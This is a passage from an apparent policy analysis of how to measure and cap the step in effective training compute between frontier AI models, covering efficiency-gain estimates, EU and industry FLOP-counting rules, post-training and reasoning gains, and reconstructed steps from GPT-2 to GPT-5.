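The commenter's other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly train models to do well on known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text. Reasoning models raise their scores by doing more computation for each answer, which training FLOP doesn't include. All three effects make newer models seem to need less training compute to reach the same ability than they really do.

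Scher checked his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the FLOP to train and did better on benchmarks. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 40-fold in a year. The base versions of the two models, which had not been trained to reason, scored about the same on a different set of tests. The saving in FLOP is therefore probably real, but much of the improvement in ability comes from reasoning, and the smaller model uses many more tokens for each answer.

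Scher's own estimate of the efficiency gain is lower than his headline figure, at about 20 times a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher forecast that by 29 September 2026 the least compute needed to train a model with a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. His critic expected 3 × 10²³, a fall of about 13 times. The forecast date has now passed, but a fair check needs the version of the index that Scher used.

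Ho and colleagues had tried the same method on their own capability score. They found yearly reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of 10, and put the result in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher replies that their main method has no more data behind it, since its value of k is based on only 12 models.

### Combining the estimates

The table puts the main results on the same yearly scale.

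| Source | Measure | Method | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | loss | equation with release date | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | time horizon | slope from two families | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | capability score | slope from three families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | capability score | regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
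| Ho and colleagues | capability score | least FLOP | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 across score levels |
| Scher | benchmark index | least FLOP | 16 (median), 57 (weighted) | 2 to 30,000 across score levels |

Ho collected most of these estimates in the appendix to the Epoch AI post. His best guess is 10 times a year (80% interval 2 to 50). This is higher than the estimates based on loss, partly because he adds an allowance for post-training, where there is too little public data to fit a trend. He says his guess might change from one day to the next.

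His main argument for a gain of several times a year is that different methods all give fast rates. He adds that the improvement from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b works out at 2 to 5 times a year. But the methods are less independent than they look, because Scher, Ho's team, and Whitfill and colleagues all use Epoch AI's FLOP estimates. Many of those estimates are guesses about models whose developers publish nothing, and an error in them would affect all three results.

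Ho also has doubts about his own figure. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference, but he isn't sure they fully account for it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates near 3 or 4 times a year, with halving times of 8, 6 and about 7.5 months. The first is the 2024 estimate for training to a given loss, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei. The third comes from the falling price of running finished models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. It is weak support for the other two, because a price can fall when a company finds a cheaper way to run a model, with no change in the FLOP needed to train it.

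### Catching up and moving the frontier

The estimates in the table differ partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is how quickly the FLOP needed for an ability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods bring to the best models at a given level of compute. Scher measures catch-up, as his title says. Tracking the least FLOP needed to reach a fixed score always measures catch-up, because it requires later models that match an earlier one.

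Catching up is often easier than advancing the frontier. A follower can train on text that the leading model wrote, copy published methods, and aim at a target it knows to be reachable. None of these helps the leader go further. Suppose a leading company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later a rival matches it with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a catch-up gain of 20 times. If the leader then trains a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP, its step in effective compute may be much smaller than 20 times, because part of the rival's gain came from using the leader's own model.

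Frontier progress can be the faster of the two. If returns to compute diminish rapidly at the frontier, matching a better method by scaling alone would take an enormous amount of compute, so the method would have a very high multiplier. Distillation also may not explain much of the gap between the estimates. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their main analysis, they found a yearly gain of about 5 times, close to the 6 times they found without them. But that analysis follows the highest-scoring models, which developers seldom distil.

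A cap on the step needs the frontier figure, because it compares a leading developer's new model with its last one. The catch-up figure is easier to obtain but comes too late. The least-FLOP method can't produce it until somebody has matched the new model with fewer FLOP, long after the developer has finished training. The frontier figure depends on how many FLOP the old recipe would have needed to match the new model. Released models seldom provide this number, because few developers train an old recipe again at a much larger scale.

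A developer behind the frontier that adopts its rivals' methods all at once could take a step of 50 times or more in effective compute without improving on the world's best model. A cap that compares each developer only with its own past models would stop that developer first.

Even a perfect figure for frontier progress would be an average over the field, but a regulator would have to apply the cap to one developer. A company with a research breakthrough might improve its efficiency 20-fold in a year when the average is 6-fold, and a company with a bad year might manage only 2-fold. If the regulator used the average for both, it would be assuming that all developers have equally good methods at the same date, which is the assumption Whitfill criticised in the 2024 study.

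## Counting training compute and the gains that pretraining loss misses

A regulator measuring one developer's step has to work from that developer's records, which can establish raw training compute better than any other part of the step. Even so, two honest engineers could report different totals for the same model, because they might calculate FLOP differently or disagree about which work to count.

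### Two ways to count FLOP

An engineer who knows a model's design can estimate its training compute as six FLOP per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two FLOP (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters in use count. The formula leaves out some smaller operations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Both figures come from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper.

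Someone who knows only about the hardware can multiply chip time by speed:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer used H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation in language-model training is typically 20% to 60%, so an outsider who knew only the chip-hours could narrow the total only to between 2.6 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

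Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and an earlier comparison they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and using the geometric mean of the two. The Commission asks for less, letting a developer use either method, or another one, as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also accepts shortcuts in its brief *Measuring Training Compute*, such as ignoring minor layers of the network, if together they change the total by less than 5%.

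An error of 30% is small relative to a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a step is the ratio of two counts, and errors in both can compound. Suppose a developer reports 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its last model and 5 × 10²⁶ for its new one. If the first figure is 30% too low and the second 30% too high, the true ratio is about 2.7. If the errors are reversed, it is about 9.3. Opposite errors are unlikely when the developer uses one method for both models, because a utilisation figure that is wrong by the same proportion each time cancels out in the ratio.

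The precision of the numbers also affects the count. Halving their length in bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so an engineer who uses the peak speed for the wrong format can be off by a factor of 2. The Commission and the Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This is reasonable for common formats, since a model trained with 32-bit numbers does only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers and the same FLOP. One-bit formats are harder to handle. Erben and colleagues suggest that for these the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16, which would cut the count about 38-fold, but they derived that figure from energy use rather than the number of operations.

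### Which work counts

| Work | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs that update the final model | yes | yes | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | no rule | yes, including rejected samples | no, if other models could reuse it |
| Generating public synthetic data | no rule | no | no |
| Training a teacher model | no rule | no | no |
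| Training a reward model, which grades answers | no rule | no | usually no |
| Discarded runs | no | no | no |

The Commission's general rule is that developers count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, except compute for work that helped only through what people learned from it. If a developer trains three versions of a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and keeps one, it reports 2 × 10²⁵. If lessons from the other two improve its methods, that gain would appear in the efficiency multiplier instead.

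Synthetic data is training text that another model wrote. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, because other developers could reuse the text like any other dataset and an auditor often can't tell which model wrote it. They admit that the AI Act itself lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Microsoft trained phi-4 on an unusually large amount of synthetic text, and generating it took about 25% of the model's pretraining budget, according to a post that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind.

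In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it. A count that left out the search would miss more than 99% of the compute. The Commission's general rule would include the search, and so would the test proposed by Erben and colleagues, which is whether the work depends on the current state of the model.

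The rules differ most when a developer builds one model out of several. Suppose it trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into a mixture of experts. The Commission and the Forum would add up the compute of all ten, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single model, which used 10²⁵ FLOP, because they expect the combination to reuse existing abilities more than create new ones. Under a cap on the step, that tenfold difference could decide whether the model was legal.

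Chip-hours are easier to check from outside than a model's design, but they work poorly for rules with exceptions. To save memory, developers often calculate some values twice instead of storing them. Both the Forum and the Commission leave out the repeated work, but a total from chip-hours includes it. Chip-hours also make it hard to separate two programs that share a chip. Erben and colleagues still prefer counting chip-hours for regulation, partly because it reveals less about a company's design, and they advise against excluding specific techniques.

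### What an exact count leaves out

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more of it usually meant a more capable model. Epoch AI and its co-writers describe three problems for policies that still rely on that relationship:

- Some FLOP improve a model much more than others. OpenAI's o1 probably came from GPT-4o with extra reinforcement learning that used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Its score rose from 48% to 77% on a test of PhD-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics.
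- Developers use compute outside the pretraining and post-training runs that regulators usually add up. They train teacher models and reward models and generate synthetic data.
- A finished model can do more when its developer connects it to good tools. Anthropic's Claude Code makes Claude a much better programmer by giving it access to outside tools and databases.

The post argues that counting compute is still useful, because developers allocate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. Compute counts are therefore enough to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but not to measure the step between two models. For example, according to a 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

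Pretraining loss misses some gains in capability. A model that has learned to use a web browser or work through a proof may not predict ordinary text any better, and giving it more time to think about each question doesn't change its loss.

### Gains from post-training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted these gains into training compute. They calculated compute-equivalent gains by matching models on benchmark scores instead of loss.

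The team searched published papers, without running new experiments, for cases where an improved model beat a larger model that lacked the improvement. Each case gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

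| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Running cost, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training on cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |
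| The same, with a vote among many answers | over 6 on science, over 2,000 on mathematics | 10% | over 16 to over 64 |
| InstructGPT, trained on human preferences | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the techniques gained more than a factor of 5, and fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure. They warn that a technique with a gain of 5 on one benchmark usually helps less overall than five times the training compute would, because extra pretraining improves a model at almost everything. They did not measure the techniques' combined gain, or how the gains change with scale. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, usually helps larger models more.

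The low cost matters for a cap because other companies can add these improvements too. A company with access to a model could fine-tune it or build an agent around it months after release. The model might then perform like one well above the cap, even though it was within the cap when its developer measured it.

### Distillation

Davidson and colleagues found that training a small model on detailed explanations from a larger one gave a gain of about 10 for a one-time 2.5% increase in training compute. In distillation proper, the smaller student model learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token. If the next word in the text is "river", the student also learns that the teacher gave "stream" a high probability and "teapot" a very low one, so it learns more from each token than it would from the text alone.

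DistilBERT is an early example. It kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Counting only the student's compute gives it an efficiency multiplier of up to 33. Counting the teacher's training as well brings the total to about 103% of BERT's compute and the multiplier to slightly below 1.

Matching on ability handles the simplest case of distillation correctly. DistilBERT was slightly weaker than BERT, so its effective compute was slightly lower and the step from teacher to student was less than 1. The danger is that a developer could train a large teacher, keep it private and release only the student. Meta trained its small and medium Llama 4 models partly by distilling Behemoth, a much larger model. Under the Commission's counting rules, the student's total would leave out the compute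 used to train the teacher. A cap would therefore have to cover every large model when the developer trains it, including those it never releases.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually make one by applying reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fit an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, find the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divide it by GPT-4o's compute.

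The gain on the PhD-level science questions is about 9x. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks and for Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates range from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. The reasoning models they studied probably took less than 20% more training compute, so a developer could make a tenfold step in effective compute with almost no change in its FLOP count.

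The model then takes more compute to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplies that by 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the extra thinking and half to the training itself. For a tenfold gain, each contributes a factor of a little over 3.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford interprets the same Claude data differently. He compares the two models at equal output lengths and finds the older one only slightly behind, so he credits most of the gain to longer thinking. The newer model writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens even without extended thinking, and Ho and Berg count the benefit of those tokens as a gain from training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

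All these estimates rest on guesses about which models are related. Nobody outside OpenAI knows that o1 came from GPT-4o, and Ho and Berg say o3 may have come from GPT-4.1. They also fitted the curve to models that improved through better pretraining methods as well as more compute. This makes extra compute look more useful than it is, so they may have underestimated the gain.

### How reinforcement learning scales

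A large gain from a little reinforcement learning doesn't mean that ten times as much would bring another large gain. Ord compared two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. Multiplying the computation for each answer by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

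To compare these with pretraining, Ord uses two older estimates that 1,000 times the run-time computation is worth about 100 times the training compute. That gives a rule of thumb:

equivalent increase in pretraining = (increase in run-time computation)^(2/3) = (increase in reinforcement learning)^(1/3)

A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would need about a million times the reinforcement learning compute. The rule also roughly matches Ho and Berg's central estimate of 10. Ord estimates that thinking increased about 30 times for Claude's reasoning model, and 30^(2/3) is 9.7.

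Ord's rule implies that a cap on raw FLOP would first miss the gains from reinforcement learning and later exaggerate them. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute. A tenfold increase raises total FLOP by only about 9%, but it is worth as much as 2.2 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase is still worth 2.2 times but raises total FLOP 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached this parity by July 2025, and in November Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far behind.

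Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps that took little compute, after which a million-fold increase in compute would take about five years of the world's electricity. His evidence comes almost entirely from one company's charts, mostly for one kind of mathematics test, and a better training method could change the exponents. Three months earlier, Ho and Berg had expected the returns to reasoning training to stay high for at least a year because the approach was so new.

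The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this, but progress has not visibly slowed since it sped up in 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 a year that its earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reported. Developers could have kept up that pace with more reinforcement learning, longer thinking or better methods, and the index can't separate their effects.

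Counting rules also matter more in 2026 because, under the timetable in its guidelines, the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. A company that leaves reinforcement learning out of its training compute total therefore risks a penalty. Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity would miss nearly all the gains described in this section unless his other measurements cover them.

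### Matching on benchmarks instead of loss

An auditor could measure the gain from reinforcement learning by matching models on benchmark scores instead of pretraining loss. If a small model with this training does as well on a test as a large one without it, the ratio of their compute is the efficiency gain for that test. But the ratio changes from one test to the next, so no single multiplier covers them all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency.

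The gain from InstructGPT ranged from none to more than 3,900-fold, depending on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, Ho and Berg found a gain 4 times larger on competition mathematics than on science questions. They saw essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked, and little or none on a test of creative writing. A combined figure therefore depends on the mix of tests. Suppose a developer gains 100-fold on mathematics and nothing on writing. With equal weights on a logarithmic scale, the combined multiplier is 10. With three quarters of the weight on mathematics, it is 32. A regulator with a cap of 20 would allow the model under the first weighting and forbid it under the second.

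The acceleration in AI progress is similarly uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures that emphasize mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers. It found none on an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Reinforcement learning may not have targeted such restricted conditions. There is also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

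Run-time compute causes a different problem, because the effective-compute multiplier can change while the model stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking uses 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which by Ord's rule is worth 5 to 7 times the pretraining compute. OpenAI's o1 went from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in run-time compute, and across that range the same model could appear to have anywhere from 1 to 22 times the effective compute.

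An auditor would have to fix a budget for each question, and every choice has a drawback. A short budget hides much of the benefit of reasoning training, which mainly helps a model make good use of longer thinking. A fixed dollar budget buys more every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models, partly because of cheaper hardware and market forces. The measured step would then include progress unrelated to the developer's training. A very large budget comes closest to what a determined misuser could spend, but it has no natural upper limit, since a user can run more copies or let them work for longer.

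There may also be no reference model to compare with. Ho and Berg point out that when the gain is very large, the equivalent pretraining run is hypothetical, because there isn't enough text to train a model at that scale. A developer could fill the gap with synthetic text, but that would probably change the curve.

A regulator could replace the single multiplier with separate measurements of the step in each area that matters, such as hacking or biology, at stated budgets, and apply the cap to the largest result. This would catch a model that had jumped ahead in one dangerous area while barely improving elsewhere. But the largest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high. If the true step were 5 in each of ten areas, and each estimate were typically off by a factor of 2, independently of the others, the largest estimate would be around 15.

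## Estimated steps between past frontier models

Averages over the whole field don't show how large a step one developer took between two particular models. These steps are easiest to estimate for OpenAI's GPT series, because it goes back to 2018 and Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of most of its main models. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's efficiency multipliers, so they have to multiply the ratio of training FLOP by an efficiency gain based on an assumed yearly rate.

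### Reconstructing the steps

The table does this for four steps. It uses the yearly gains Ho gave in the Epoch AI post, with 2 as the low rate, 10 as the best guess and 50 as the high rate. The three figures in each of the last two columns correspond to those rates.

| Step | Raw training compute (FLOP) | Ratio | Years between releases | Efficiency gain | Step in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
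| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 4 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ | 75 | 1.3 | 2.5 / 20 / 160 | 180 / 1,500 / 12,000 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 3 × 10²³ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70 | 2.8 | 7 / 630 / 57,000 | 490 / 44,000 / 4 million |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, FLOP from benchmark scores | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 2.0 | 4 / 100 / 2,500 | 12 / 300 / 7,600 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, FLOP from hardware | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 13 | 2.0 | 4 / 100 / 2,500 | 50 / 1,300 / 32,000 |
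| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | no estimate for GPT-5 | 1 (assumed) | 2.4 | 5 / 250 / 12,000 | 5 / 250 / 12,000 |

The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are Epoch AI estimates that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, collected in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted the orders of magnitude between past models to forecast future ones. He put GPT-4 at 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 27 to 133 times GPT-3's compute. The table instead uses 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch AI estimated from GPT-4's hardware and training time for its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

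The yearly rates probably don't apply to the older models. Ho's best guess describes recent progress and includes post-training, and he is unsure how fast efficiency improved before post-training took off. Aschenbrenner describes the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as basically a simple scale-up, so that step was probably not far above the FLOP ratio of 75, which would make the table's 1,500 much too high. OpenAI could scale up quickly because GPT-2 was a small experiment and there was plenty of computing power for a larger one. For GPT-4, OpenAI needed an entirely new cluster of chips.

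Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms made training 10 to 100 times more efficient between GPT-2 and GPT-4. This excludes what he calls "unhobbling", which covers post-training, tools and similar improvements. FLOP grew 3,000 to 10,000 times over the same period, so on his figures effective compute grew 30,000 to 1 million times. Ho's tenfold yearly gain would make training more than 12,000 times more efficient over those just over four years, far above Aschenbrenner's range. The estimate based on pretraining loss, 2.8 times a year, gives about 70 times, which is within his range.

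For the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 alone, Aschenbrenner guesses that algorithms supplied roughly half of the increase in effective compute. He bases this on price, since OpenAI charged about the same for GPT-4 at its release as it had for GPT-3, although GPT-4 was far more capable. If he means half on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency and physical compute each rose about 70 times, and effective compute rose about 4,900 times. He calls the calculation naive and oversimplified. The result falls within the table's range of 490 to 4 million, but that range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence.

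### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

GPT-4.5 has two rows because its two FLOP estimates differ about fourfold. Epoch AI derived the lower estimate from benchmark scores. It fitted curves of score against training compute for models whose compute it knew, then found the compute at which the curves reach GPT-4.5's scores. On held-out models, the method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

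A FLOP estimate based on benchmark scores partly measures effective compute. If GPT-4.5 used better methods than the models behind the curves, it would need fewer FLOP to reach its scores than the curves suggest, and the estimate would count its better methods as extra compute. Multiplying that estimate by an efficiency gain, as the table does, counts part of the gain twice.

The higher figure is calculated from estimates of chip count and training time. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI has better evidence for the chip count and training time than for the total FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, so at 40% utilisation the total is between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.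 The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 2.7 × 10²⁶, or 13 times GPT-4's compute. The total falls to the benchmark figure only with the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 20% utilisation.

OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump", according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model. OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 on several clusters at once because no single one had enough compute. It is unclear from the remark whether Tootoonchian meant raw or effective compute. If he meant effective compute, the whole step was about 10x, including the gains from better methods.

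A comparison with Meta's models also suggests that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was small. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow uses eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute when methods barely change. Assuming that GPT-4.5 used 10 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, its scores are on or slightly above this trend. If the trend also holds for OpenAI's models, the step in effective compute was not far above 10 times, and two years of better methods added little.

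That is hard to reconcile with the table's central figures of 300 and 1,300. The discrepancy may be partly because Ho's rate includes reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 did not have. The benchmarks also may not have measured some of GPT-4.5's gains.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation than for the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier.

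Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and doing so took far less additional compute because post-training started from such a low level.

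Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, the new techniques would give equal performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch stresses that the saving is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and made an even better model, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Experiments on larger models are slower and use more compute, and good post-training data takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming, and some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming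 than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". These are all inferences from outside OpenAI, but they fit its prices, which were 10 to 15 times higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o.

The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was smaller than 1 in raw FLOP, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including programming and search. A cap on the growth of raw FLOP would have counted it as a step backwards. For example, if GPT-5 used half of GPT-4.5's compute and its methods were 9 times as efficient, the step in effective compute would be 4.5, which is above a cap of 4.

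The comparison also leaves out the compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though less to train the final model.

In September 2025 Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining compute in eight months. Epoch thought this rapid growth could continue for little more than a year.

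### The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Epoch AI's list has no FLOP figure for GPT-5, but Epoch notes elsewhere that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute. If that was also true of GPT-5, most of the step came from better methods and data. The table's figures are for no growth in FLOP, which gives a step of a factor of 250 at Ho's best guess and between 5 and 12,000 across his interval. If FLOP grew threefold, these become 750 and roughly 16 to 36,000.

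The AI Futures model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, gives a much larger step of 10,000. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has checked it against a training run. It implies that effective compute grew about 46-fold a year over the 29 months between the two releases. A developer that limited each step to 4 would need between six and seven steps to reach the same total. If FLOP grew threefold, better methods and data accounted for the remaining factor of 3,300, or about 29-fold a year, which is in the upper part of Ho's interval.

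Two other estimates are based on the models' capabilities, so they don't need a FLOP figure for GPT-5. GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4 on the capability score of Ho and colleagues. Converting this difference into a step in effective compute requires k, the number of points gained when FLOP grow about 2.7 times. The step is about 520 with their average k, somewhat over 300 with the k from the first LLaMA family alone, and about 6,300 with the k from LLaMA 3.1.

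The other estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which was 25 times longer for GPT-5 than for GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. At Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.454, a 25-fold rise corresponds to about 1,200 times the effective compute. If the slope is only 0.35 at the frontier, the increase is about 9,900 times, almost the same as the AI Futures figure of 10,000. Nobody has measured the slope for models of GPT-5's size, so this agreement doesn't confirm the AI Futures figure.

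The yearly rates that Anthropic used, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for post-training, give a lower figure of about 165 over 2.4 years, before any growth in FLOP. Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast happens to give the same 250 as Ho's best guess. He expected FLOP and algorithms each to add half an order of magnitude a year, but FLOP probably grew much less than that for GPT-5.

No experiment could decide between these numbers, because OpenAI would have to train a model with GPT-4's methods that matched GPT-5. If the step was 250-fold, that would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 11 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, the largest run in its list. If the step was 10,000-fold, it would take about 460 times Grok 3's compute, and there would not be enough text for such a run.

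Longer thinking at run time can't replace that compute either. The source of the 10,000 figure cites METR's results for GPT-4o, a later and better model than GPT-4. GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about 10 minutes no matter how many tokens it is allowed, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. A comparison based on short, easy tasks would therefore understate the step.

### What the steps bought

Raw FLOP was a poor guide to growth in the time horizon across generations. According to Epoch AI, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Adjusted for the time between releases, it grew about 3.6-fold a year in the earlier step and 3.8-fold a year in the later one. But raw FLOP grew 70-fold in the earlier step and perhaps threefold or less in the later one. A tenfold cap on raw FLOP growth between models would have forbidden GPT-3 and GPT-4 but probably allowed GPT-5.

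Ordinary benchmarks can't track progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5, because any test that GPT-3 could partly do was too easy by the time GPT-5 appeared. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 93% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch instead compared each new model with its predecessor, using tests that were prominent at the time and that the predecessor did poorly on. Choosing tests this way leaves room for large gains, and Epoch warns that the choice is subjective.

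GPT-4 scores 125.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Dividing the 24.2-point gain by the size of the step in orders of magnitude of effective compute gives the points gained per tenfold increase.

| Estimate of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Step | Growth per year | Points per factor of ten | Points for a 4-fold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's low rate, same FLOP | 5 | 2 | 33 | 20 |
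| Anthropic's rates for algorithms and post-training, same FLOP | 165 | 8 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
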